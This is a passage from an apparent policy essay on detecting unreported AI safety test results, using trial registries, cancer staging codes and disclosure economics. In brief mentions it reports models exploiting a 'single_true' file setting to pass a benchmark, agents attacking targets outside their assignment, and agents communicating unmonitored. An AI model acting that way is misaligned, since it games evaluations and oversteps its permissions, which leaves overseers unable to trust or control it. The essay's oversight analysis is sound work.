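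The reader then looks at the report on the previous model and finds a score on an automated chemistry benchmark. Such a benchmark takes little effort to run again, so the company has probably run it on the new model, and the reader changes the cell to S2. An earlier human uplift trial would be weaker evidence that the company had repeated the test, because these trials take many people and a lot of time. A company may also leave a benchmark out of a report for a harmless reason, for example because recent models all score close to 100% and it no longer tells them apart.

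Next, the reader checks what the company's partners have published. Suppose a government institute has announced that it tested this model for chemical risks before launch. If it tested the same version, the reader knows that a result exists, and the cell moves from S2 to R1. The announcement does not show that the company ran its own test, so the reader should record who did the testing.

Related results can be just as good evidence that a missing result was measured, as in the epilepsy trials. If the report gives scores for three of a benchmark's four parts, the company almost certainly has the fourth. If it gives a combined score for biology and chemistry questions, the company almost certainly has the chemistry score too, because it needed the chemistry answers to calculate the combined one.

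Finally, the reader asks the company. A reply such as "we ran it and the score was 62%" settles the matter, and "we did not run it" changes the cell to a V. The Danish survey gives reason to treat a bare denial with some caution, particularly if it conflicts with the other clues. Kirkham and colleagues recommend that at least two people classify each missing result independently and discuss any differences, and they encourage reviewers to publish their reasons. These steps matter even more for AI than for medicine, where experts usually know roughly what a given kind of trial measures. AI developers change their tests from one model to the next, so two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a missing test was likely to have been run.

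### A documented case from AI

There is good evidence that AI developers have obtained test results that the public never saw. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score each model and publishes a leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of these contests from January to March 2025 and identified the developers behind the anonymous models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Developers did not have to publish these variants' scores, so they could test many and put only the best one on the public leaderboard.

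This practice can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. When they submitted two different variants of a larger model, the gap was 38 points, and nine models ranked between them.

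LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators point out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. They say any developer could test private variants, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. They also reject the paper's simulation of how much a developer could gain, because its result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of this gain, giving it as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

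LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that a developer who tests several different variants may just be finding the best one, which is part of what a benchmark is for. That is a reasonable defense, but luck can still matter early on. In the experiment with identical copies, the margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants would on average score about 20 points too high until more votes came in.

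Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. They agree, however, that scores exist for variants that were never released and that readers cannot see them. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently. LMArena proposed a smaller change. It would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

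The case shows that withholding results can be a routine part of choosing which model to release. It doesn't show that Meta or anyone else hid a dangerous result, because the leaderboard measures which answers people prefer. Even the published score could mislead. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

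### What to infer from silence

When there are no other clues, the reader can still consider what a developer with a good result would have done. Suppose a test gives every model a safety score between 0 and 1, with scores spread evenly over that range, and everyone knows that every developer has run it. If nobody published, readers would assume that each model had the average score of 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. The remaining models would average only 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only those at the bottom had nothing to gain. Economists call this process unraveling. Under these assumptions, a reader should treat an unpublished score as the worst possible score. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the unraveling result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

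Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information that would affect the share price but not future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager who withholds bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, an AI developer that withholds a bad test result can pass for one that never ran the test.

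Suppose 50 of 100 developers have run the test, and the other 50 developers' models would average 0.5 if tested. At first, the 25 tested developers with scores below 0.5 stay silent. Their scores average 0.25, so the 75 silent developers average about 0.417. A developer with a score of 0.45 now does better by publishing. As such developers publish, the average of the silent group falls slightly further and settles at 0.414. A developer with exactly that score does equally well by publishing or staying silent, and everyone below it stays silent.

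About 21 of the 50 developers who ran the test stay silent, as do the 50 who never ran it. Only 29% of the silent developers have therefore run the test, so a reader should lower their estimate of a silent developer's model slightly, from 0.5 to 0.41.

In general, let q be the share of developers who have tested, μ the average score of all models, F(x) the share of models with scores below x, and t the cut-off below which tested developers stay silent. The cut-off has to equal the average score of the silent group, which leads to this equation:

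(1 − q)(μ − t) = q × ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral running from the lowest possible score to t.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a more general form of the equation, but uses q for the share without information. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, μ is 0.5 and the integral is t²/2, so t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)) and the tested share of the silent group is 1 − √(1 − q).

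| Share of developers who tested (q) | Cut-off, and average score of the silent (t) | Share of the silent who tested |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Even if 90% of developers have tested, almost a third of those that report no result have none to withhold. Silence is close to proof of a bad result only when nearly all developers have tested.

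A reader can also use the table for a single developer by treating q as the probability that this developer ran the test, and can estimate q using the clues from the ORBIT method. If a developer's framework and earlier reports suggest a 90% chance that it ran the test, its silence should count against it far more than if there were no sign of a test.

The figures depend on several assumptions:

- Developers want readers to think their models are as safe as possible.
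- A developer can hide a result but cannot fake one.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Developers of dangerous models are just as likely to test as developers of safe ones.
- Readers know q and the spread of scores, and they reason correctly.
- A developer that has not tested cannot prove it.

Publishing usually has drawbacks, since it takes staff time and details of a weapons test could help an attacker. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as losing 0.1 on the safety scale, and half of developers have tested, the cut-off for publishing rises from 0.41 to 0.52. Some developers with above-average results then stay silent too. Even if every developer has tested, those with scores below 0.2 don't publish, so the unraveling stops before every result is published.

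Costs also differ between developers in ways that outsiders cannot see. Bertomeu and colleagues found that company managers publish a good deal of bad news in their earnings forecasts, which should not happen under the simpler models. They explain this by costs that vary between companies. AI developers sometimes publish unwelcome results too, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If a developer has a record of publishing such results, its silence is less worrying than the table suggests.

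How long a result has been missing also matters. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) extends Dye's model to a company that receives private information at unpredictable times between its compulsory reports. The longer the company stays silent, the more likely it is that managers have received bad news and withheld it, so investors gradually lower their estimate of the company's value. By the same logic, a missing test result is weaker evidence of withholding on the day a model is released than six months later, when the developer has had plenty of time to run the test.

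The assumption about proof creates a problem for honest developers. If readers believe that 90% of developers have tested, they will estimate a silent developer's model at 0.24, although the average untested model scores 0.5. A developer that hasn't run the test would therefore like to say so, but a developer with a score of 0.1 would benefit just as much from the same statement. ORBIT's "no risk" rating for a V is therefore too generous if the reader has only the developer's word for it. The statement is much more credible if someone with access to the company's test records has confirmed it.

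## Fixing the list of tests before the results are known

Readers have no dated list of the tests a developer planned, so they often have to guess whether it ran a particular test. Before a medical trial starts, researchers enter what they will measure, and when, in a public database called a trial registry. Anyone can later compare the results with the plan.

### How a trial registry exposes an omission

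The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 under the US National Library of Medicine. For example, a team testing a painkiller would create a dated public entry that names its main outcome as the change in patients' pain scores between the start of treatment and week 12. If the team later switches to week 6, the site keeps the old version, so readers can see what changed and when. After the trial, the team fills in a results table for each planned outcome, so readers can see if one is missing.

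ClinicalTrials.gov staff review each submission before the site posts it. The site had results for nearly 27,000 studies by June 2017, according to *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions* by Dobbins, Cox and colleagues. The reviewers' checklist, *Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018), requires a team to report all the data it collected on its planned primary and secondary outcomes or give a valid explanation. If the team analyzed no participants for an outcome, it must say why, for example that it never collected the data. Teams may add outcomes they thought of later, but they label these "post-hoc". The reviewers look for errors and inconsistencies, but the checklist says they cannot guarantee that the information is true.

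In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that it would require clinical trials to be registered as a condition of publication. For trials that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, researchers had to register before the first patient joined. They had until September 2005 to register earlier trials. The number of registered studies grew nearly tenfold between May 2005 and 2013, according to the National Library of Medicine, although a 2007 US law also contributed. AI developers publish their own model reports, so no journal editor can reject a report because its tests weren't registered.

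### What the side-effect fields record

The results form has three tables for harms: deaths from any cause, serious side effects, and other side effects. For each group of patients, the team enters how many people were affected and how many were "at risk". The official *Adverse Event Data Preparation Checklist* defines people at risk of a side effect as those the team assessed for it and who therefore could have had one.

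The number of people at risk can differ from the number of patients the team assigned to a group. CU Anschutz's *Number of Participants “At Risk” versus “Affected” in the Adverse Events Module* gives the example of a trial in which 50 people take drug A and then drug B, and another 50 take them in the opposite order. All 100 people took both drugs under observation, so each drug has 100 people at risk. One person had a serious side effect on drug A and nobody had one on drug B, so the entries are 1/100 and 0/100.

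If a trial did not monitor patients for serious side effects, its entry is 0/0 because no patients count as at risk. A trial that monitored 100 patients and found no serious side effects would be entered as 0/100. A zero alone would not distinguish the two. The reviewers' checklist applies the same principle to patients' characteristics at the start of a trial, where teams must not enter "0" for missing data and should write "NA" with an explanation.

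The team also states how it looked for side effects. "Systematic assessment" means it checked every patient in the same way, for example with a questionnaire or a regular blood test. "Non-systematic assessment" means it recorded what patients happened to mention. A result of 0/100 is much more reassuring after a systematic search, especially for a symptom that patients might not notice or might be embarrassed to bring up.

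These fields still leave gaps. Teams need to list a non-serious side effect only if it affected more than a set share of patients in at least one group, and they can set that share as high as 5%. In a group of 1,000 people, 50 could have had headaches without a row for headaches in the table. The tables also list only side effects that occurred, so a reader who finds no row for hearing loss cannot tell whether anyone tested the patients' hearing, unless the team had named hearing as a planned outcome. The side-effect fields therefore work best for broad groups of harms, and a specific harm needs its own entry in the plan.

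### Whether a fixed plan changes the results

The best-known evidence comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

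Kaplan and Irvin also checked the later trials' other outcomes. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main measure after seeing the results, almost half of these trials could have reported a success. Some of those benefits may have been real, but chance alone can produce many apparent ones. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure, a trial with 20 independent measures has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent benefit.

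This comparison cannot show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more directly involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives. Placebo use was similar in both periods, at 60% of the early trials and 64% of the late ones.

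By a rough count of their list, 16 of the 30 early trials used a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or artery width as the primary outcome, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Treatments often improve such measurements without preventing deaths or heart attacks. This difference does not explain the whole drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number with a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

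The second complication is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before its results were published. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before the registry opened, so researchers could have chosen or revised the registered outcomes while those trials were under way.

Very large trials often fail to find a benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and 33 (28%) had a significant primary result in favor of the treatment. The 57% before 2000 looks high compared with that figure, but the 8% afterwards also looks low.

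Psychologists have a stricter form of registration called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that studies with plans fixed in advance tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies, citing Scheel and others (2021) on registered reports, among other work. Part of this difference may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Part may also come from the guarantee of publication, since some of the null results would otherwise have gone unpublished.

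AI researchers can produce misleading results more easily than medical researchers, because another run may take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro simulated this with a test of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number someone has just seen. Across 2,430 reasonable ways to set up the test, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. A researcher who reported only one setup could have supported almost any conclusion.

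Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a remedy in which a researcher publishes the full test and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. To see whether this works, they used tasks in which any apparent effect had to be false. In one, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so a setup counted as misleading if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

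Researchers tried 11 setups on 20 models. In about 73% of cases, a setup that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. They had published their plan in March 2026, and on the first eligible model released after that, six of seven misleading setups failed. Some of the original false effects were presumably luck, since random guessing on 100 pairs of diaries would pass the 53% mark about 31% of the time. Fixing a plan in advance protects readers from lucky results as well as from deliberate manipulation.

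### Safety frameworks as a list fixed in advance

A company's safety framework already names dangers before the company tests its next model, but it usually describes a level of ability and leaves the company to choose the tests. For example, many different tests could provide evidence that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This is like registering a clinical trial that will measure pain without specifying which scale it will use or after how many weeks.

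OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a list of tests can change between models. In cybersecurity, the company retired two tests, an internal set of hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, because recent models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. In biology, it replaced two of the three tests it had used for its Critical threshold, which concerns helping experts create new biological threats. It reported results from the retired tests one last time.

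| Biology test | Status | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of altered virus shells | Kept | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | New | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | New | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus and its bacterial host (lower is better) | New | 9.40 | 12.58 |
| Choice of proteins that bind to a target | Retired | 30% | 0% |
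| Design of DNA sequences | Retired | 90% | 11% |

(Some of the best scores come from a version of Astra without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.)

OpenAI retired the two biology tests because their scores could be misleading, not because Astra scored too high. In the protein-binding test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a file setting whose name included "single_true". In the DNA test, another computer model judged the answers, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

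These are good reasons, and the last set of results makes them more convincing. Astra fell short of the threshold on all six tests, so OpenAI did not avoid an alarming result by switching tests. Readers could not have known this if OpenAI had dropped the old tests without reporting them.

Timing is harder to check, because readers have only OpenAI's word that it was already working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. OpenAI says the thresholds for the new tests are preliminary and based on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it doesn't say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores. The order probably didn't affect the verdict on the three new tests, since Astra fell well short of those thresholds. The result was closer on the virus-shell test, where Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5, as would OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which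 scored 0.529.

The Astra report also has a dated change log. According to the log, OpenAI removed a chart on September 9 that compared how often models reason about being graded or monitored, and on September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because of a setup error. The log is better than silent editing but less useful than a registry's stored history, because it includes neither the old chart nor the old scores. A reader who wants to compare the versions needs a saved copy.

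Readers also need to know how a developer designed its tests. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. It says those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Thomas and colleagues' experiment suggests that prompts which work on one model often fail on the next, even if the next model is no safer in general. The comparison therefore exaggerates any improvement, although Astra may well be more robust than its predecessors.

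### Proposals to register AI tests

AI conferences and journals do not require researchers to register experiments in advance. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that they should, though it notes that registration can add stress and make projects longer. Several groups have since worked out what registration might involve.

In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers give the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, and rules for handling refusals and garbled answers. They also disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Trying 15 prompts is often a normal part of designing a test, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have kept the one that gave the expected answer.

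Thomas and colleagues' method suits developers in one respect, because companies regularly repeat their tests on new models. It also requires researchers to define in advance which future models count, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule. Such a rule would make it harder for a developer to leave a new variant untested without anyone noticing.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a system in which researchers register their scoring rules, log every change and keep all negative results. The system ranks registered tests that pass an audit highest, followed by repeated runs without an audit, and then single runs. The project logged 147 changes to its own plan, so registration evidently leaves plenty of room to adapt, but few readers would want to check that many changes.

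Other reporting tools allow for registration but do not provide it. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit on one criterion only if a report says whether the developer registered in advance, publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret possible results. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. The cards have an optional field for marking a test as outdated or replaced, which would help readers understand why it no longer appears in a company's reports.

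None of these proposals creates a shared public registry for dangerous-capability evaluations. The table below shows what an entry in such a registry might contain, with an invented chemistry test as the example.

| Field | Example | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Help with making a chemical weapon | Before testing |
| Models covered | Every new general-purpose model, including smaller variants | Before testing |
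| Test | 200 open-ended questions, version 3 | Before testing |
| Conditions | Safeguards off, web search on, ten attempts per question | Before testing |
| Main measure | Share of questions with at least one correct answer | Before testing |
| Interpretation | 45% or more counts as reaching the capability threshold | Before testing |
| Faulty runs | Repeat once; abandon the test if more than 5% fail again | Before testing |
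| Development history | Twelve drafts of the prompt, tried on two older models | Before testing |
| Due date | A result or an explanation within 30 days of release | Before testing |
| Changes | Date, old wording, new wording and reason | When they occur |
| Result | Questions answered correctly, out of questions asked | After testing |

For tests of bad behavior, the developer could report two numbers used in medicine, the number affected and the number at risk. The number at risk would be the number of runs in which the model had a chance to misbehave and someone checked whether it did. Some results in the Astra report already take this form. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

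Distinguishing systematic from non-systematic searches would also help. OpenAI says its staff noticed agents communicating with other agents working for the same user, but that none of its measurements of agent communication cover this behavior. A registry entry could record it as a chance observation by staff, with zero runs at risk. Readers would then know that the behavior occurs and that nobody has measured how often.

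### Objections to a registry

AI tests can go out of date within months, so a fixed list might force developers to keep running useless ones. Trial registries address this problem by allowing changes and recording them. A developer could retire a saturated test at any time if it gave the date and the reason. It could also run the old and new tests side by side once, as OpenAI did in biology, so that readers can see whether the switch affected the conclusion.

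Developers might train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the questions could also help someone build a weapon. A developer can avoid both problems with a sealed entry. To make one, the developer runs the file of questions through a standard program that turns it into a short code, called a hash, and publishes only the code and the date. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a different code, so an auditor who later receives the file can recompute the code and confirm that the questions have not changed since that date.

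If a sealed file contains only a threshold, such as 45%, an outsider could discover it by computing the code for every whole number from 0 to 100 and finding the match. Adding a long random number to the file before sealing prevents this. A developer could also seal 20 versions of a plan with different thresholds and later open only the one that suits its results, so the registry should show how many sealed entries each developer has and require the developer to account for all of them by a set date. The danger, the type of test and the due date can usually stay public, since they reveal little that would help an attacker.

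Companies may also worry about revealing models they have not announced. They could avoid this by registering a rule such as "every model we release to the public" instead of the model's name.

Testers often have very little time before a launch, and writing an entry would take some of it. Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute could not finish some of its planned tests of how well people can monitor the model. But a developer could reuse most of an entry for the next model, and the entry would also make unfinished tests easier to spot. If testers discover a new danger at the last minute, they should be free to test for it immediately and label the result "post-hoc", as medical researchers do.

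The hardest problem is that a developer can run a test privately before registering it. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by waiting for a model that does not exist yet, which works well for outside researchers. But a developer has access to early versions of its next model during training, and OpenAI, by its own account, ran the protein-binding test on some of these versions. A developer would therefore have to register a test before trying it on any version of the new model, and someone with access to the developer's records would have to confirm that it did.

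## Recording a status for every risk

A registry entry shows which tests a developer planned. After testing, someone still has to record the status of each risk, including the risks nobody tested. Doctors, nurses and hospital record-keepers routinely make similar entries, and their manuals have detailed rules for distinguishing "not examined" from "examined, nothing found".

### X, 0 and blank in cancer staging

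Doctors use three letters to describe how far a cancer has spread. T stands for the original tumor, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for metastases, which are tumors in distant parts of the body. The number after each letter gives the extent, so T2 N1 M0 might describe a patient with a medium-sized tumor, a few affected lymph nodes and no known metastases. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) and the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) maintain the system.

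In cancer staging, a 0 means that doctors looked and found nothing, while an X means that they could not make an assessment. UICC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives an example of each. A patient with cancer in a lymph node in the neck is T0 if doctors examine the mouth, throat and larynx without finding the original tumor. Doctors can measure the extent of a testicular tumor only by removing the testicle, so a patient who does not have the operation is TX.

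A blank field means something different from an X. In US hospitals, registrars copy information from patients' charts into cancer databases. *Blank Vs. X* (Gress, 2023), a training presentation for the AJCC, explains that a registrar who finds nothing about the tumor in the chart should leave the field blank rather than enter TX. An X is a statement about what the doctor in charge of the patient could find out, so it has to come from that doctor. The registrar knows only that the chart has no answer. Since June 2021 the AJCC hasn't let pathologists use TX or NX either, because a pathologist may see only one specimen from the patient.

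Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a misused X. Gress describes doctors who noticed TX entries for rectal cancer in a national database and worried that hospitals were skipping the required scans. Others planned journal articles about examinations that breast cancer and melanoma patients had apparently missed. Gress told them that registrars had more likely failed to find the results. The presentation has no count of the wrong entries, so the doctors may have been partly right, but nobody could tell from the database. Gress advises registrars to put accuracy before completeness and leave a field blank if they aren't sure.

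Like the registrar, anyone who fills in a coverage table from published documents should leave a cell empty if they find nothing.

### Why doctors can no longer write MX

Doctors used to have a category, MX, for patients they could not assess for metastases. The AJCC abolished it in 2010, according to the American College of Surgeons' *M Category* (2021). *Future Perspectives on the TNM Staging for Lung Cancer* (Rami-Porta, 2021) says this was because a good medical history and a physical examination were considered enough to tell whether a patient had metastases.

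A doctor can therefore record M0 without ordering a scan. The American College of Surgeons' *Lesson 11 M Category* (2021) tells registrars to infer M0 unless they know of clinical evidence of metastasis. Doctors who are unsure choose the less advanced category, so UICC classifies a patient with a suspicious but uncertain spot on a liver ultrasound as M0. The same code can describe a patient with a clear whole-body scan, one who had only a physical examination, and one with an ambiguous result.

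The change was practical because doctors need an overall stage to choose a treatment, and they cannot assign one without an M category. It is also fairly reasonable to assume M0 for patients, since a doctor has at least examined each of them and asked about symptoms. AI models don't get a routine examination that would reveal the obvious signs of every danger, so assuming "negative unless we know otherwise" would be much less justified for them.

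The manuals are stricter about negative pathology results. A "p" before the letter means the finding comes from a pathologist, and a "c" means it comes from clinical examination. If a biopsy of a suspicious spot finds no cancer, the patient is cM0, not pM0. The American College of Surgeons explains that pM0 would require a pathologist to examine all the tissue in the body, which doesn't happen even in an autopsy, though UICC allows the category after one. Similarly, a low score on one chemistry benchmark is little evidence about the many other ways a model might help someone make a chemical weapon.

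Some cancer registries convert missing information into negative findings. *Cancer staging data collection using rules-based natural language processing for entity extraction* (Newton, Ekundayo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads pathology reports in Western Australia. If the program cannot find the information it needs, or the result is unclear, it enters an X and checks hospital records for signs that the cancer has spread. To stage more patients, the team then treated any remaining TX, NX or MX as T0, N0 or M0. Other registries make the same assumption.

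The program assigned the same stage as trained staff in 87% to 90% of cases. But the staff worked from the same pathology reports, so this agreement doesn't show that patients with missing information had no further cancer.

This assumption is especially risky if the gaps are not random. *Incomplete TNM Documentation in Gastric Cancer* found that patients with an X in their records were similar in age and sex to other patients but much less likely to have surgery. Perhaps doctors stopped investigating people who were too ill for an operation. If so, replacing each X with a 0 would make some of the sickest patients appear to have the least cancer. AI developers may likewise skip the tests that are hardest to run, which could be the tests for the most serious dangers.

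### Writing the count next to the result

US cancer registries use separate fields for the number of lymph nodes that contained cancer and the number a pathologist examined. The codes below come from NAACCR's *Data Standards and Data Dictionary*, which North American registries share.

| What happened | Nodes with cancer | Nodes examined |
|---|---|---|
| The pathologist examined 12 nodes and found no cancer | 00 | 12 |
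| The pathologist examined 12 nodes and found cancer in three | 03 | 12 |
| Nobody examined any nodes | 98 | 00 |
| The record does not show whether anyone examined nodes | 99 | 99 |

The two fields work well together, but each is easy to misread alone. "00" means a clean result in one field and no examination in the other. An analyst who averages the first field without removing the special codes would count 98 cancerous nodes for a patient whose nodes nobody examined. Code 99 is also ambiguous, because it covers both "unknown" and "not applicable". Words such as "not assessed" avoid these problems, and a computer can sort them just as easily.

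Sometimes a surgeon removes the tissue where lymph nodes should be, but the pathologist finds none in it. SEER's *General Rules*, from the US government's cancer statistics program, tell registrars to enter the code 98, because nobody has examined a node. An AI developer whose test crashes before the model gives any valid answers should likewise report that it has assessed nothing, however much work went into the test.

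UICC recommends writing the count next to the category, as in "pN0 (0/10)" for ten nodes examined and none with cancer. It accepts pN0 even if the pathologist examined fewer nodes than usual, and leaves readers to judge from the count how reliable the result is. According to *AJCC Staging* (Gress, 2026), the AJCC now requires at least six examined nodes for pN0 in salivary gland cancer and throat cancer linked to HPV. With fewer than six, the category is pNX instead.

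Suppose two of a patient's 12 lymph nodes contain cancer. A pathologist who examines three nodes at random will miss both cancerous ones about 55% of the time. A pathologist who examines six will miss both about 23% of the time. Either could report "no cancer found", so a reader would need to know how many nodes the pathologist examined to judge how much to trust the result.

### Incomplete results in breast imaging

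Radiologists in the US report breast scans with a system called BI-RADS, from the American College of Radiology. Category 1 means "negative", and category 2 means that the radiologist saw something harmless. Category 0, "incomplete", means that the radiologist cannot reach a conclusion yet.

A reader used to cancer staging could easily mistake the 0 for a clean result. US rules reduce this risk by requiring radiologists to state the assessment in words. According to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), they may add the number but cannot use it alone, and the wording must come from a fixed list of phrases such as "Negative mammogram".

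Until September 2024, a single category 0 covered both mammograms that needed more images and those that the radiologist wanted to compare with older ones. The FDA then split it into "Need additional imaging evaluation" and "Need prior mammograms for comparison". The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) uses the same division. A patient in the first category has to come back for another scan, while a patient in the second may only need a clinic to send over her earlier images.

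They also have different deadlines. A radiologist who is waiting for old images must issue a follow-up report within 30 days, whether or not the images arrive. The FDA's original rule required that report to contain a final assessment, such as "negative" or "suspicious", so a radiologist could have had to give a diagnostic assessment after only a screening scan (American College of Radiology, 2024). Seven weeks after the rule took effect, the FDA approved *MQSA Alternative Standard #25* (2024), which lets the radiologist ask for more images instead.

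A deadline stops people from leaving a result incomplete forever, but they must be free to report at the deadline that they still don't know. Otherwise, an AI developer that promises a verdict within 30 days may report a test that didn't work as one that found no risk.

Radiologists aren't supposed to use category 0 simply to put off a decision. If they have finished a diagnostic mammogram and an ultrasound but would also like an MRI, they should give a final assessment based on what they have and recommend the MRI separately. The patient then has a usable report even if the MRI never takes place. When a later scan settles an incomplete screening result, the original assessment stays at 0 in the clinic's audit, so the clinic can count how often its first scans were inconclusive.

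### "No known allergies" and other explained gaps

An empty allergy list is dangerous because a doctor may take it to mean that penicillin is safe to prescribe. HL7, which publishes FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has separate codes for different reasons a list may be empty. "Nil known" means a clinician made reasonable inquiries and found nothing to record, for instance because the patient reported no allergies. HL7 calls this "a positive statement by a clinical user" and does not allow computers to fill it in by default. "Not asked" means nobody has investigated, and "withheld" means someone has held back the list's contents.

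A negative finding can also cover only part of the question. HL7's *C-CDA on FHIR* has separate codes for "no known allergy", "no known drug allergy" and "no known food allergy". A nurse who asked only about medicines can therefore record "no known drug allergy".

It also matters where negative entries are recorded. SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* describes the general method of leaving the list empty and attaching a reason. For allergies, however, HL7 advised against this during a trial period and preferred an explicit entry for "no known allergies" among the allergy records, so that a single search finds everything about a patient's allergies, positive or negative. Model reports would benefit from the same arrangement, with untested dangers listed in the same table as positive results rather than in a footnote or a separate blog post.

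FHIR also has a longer list of reasons for any missing piece of data. HL7's *CodeSystem* (2019) defines 15 of them, several of which would suit an AI test:

- "Not asked": the usual procedure did not lead anyone to find out the value.
- "Not performed": nobody carried out the test or observation.
- "Not applicable": no value would make sense, as with the date of a man's last menstrual period.
- "Temporarily unknown": the value may become available later.
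- "Masked": the information is unavailable for privacy, security or similar reasons.

The "masked" code reveals that there is something to hide. HL7 warns that using it may itself breach confidentiality, although some situations require it. For example, a hospital that masks the result of an HIV test still reveals that the patient had one. AI developers face this problem less often, since people already know that large companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons. But if the name of a test pointed to an unfamiliar way of causing harm, the developer could use a broader name.

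### "NOT DONE" in trial data

Drug companies that send trial data to the FDA use a format called the Study Data Tabulation Model. If a patient's blood test isn't done, the company leaves the result field empty, writes "NOT DONE" in a status field and can give a reason, such as "broken equipment", in a third field. A row with a result should not have this status, so a computer can check for rows that have both.

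The format treats planned questions differently from things patients mention unprompted. Suppose a study plans to ask every patient about aspirin. The company records "Y" or "N" for patients who answered, and "NOT DONE" for patients nobody asked. If the study only records medicines that patients mention unprompted, a patient who didn't mention aspirin has no row for it, and an analyst should not assume that the patient took none.

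In these medical schemes, a blank does not count as a finding. The better ones record why a result is missing, and the lymph node rules also put the number examined next to the number affected. The exception is M0, where the manuals allow a doctor to infer a negative from very little evidence.

### How recorded negatives go wrong

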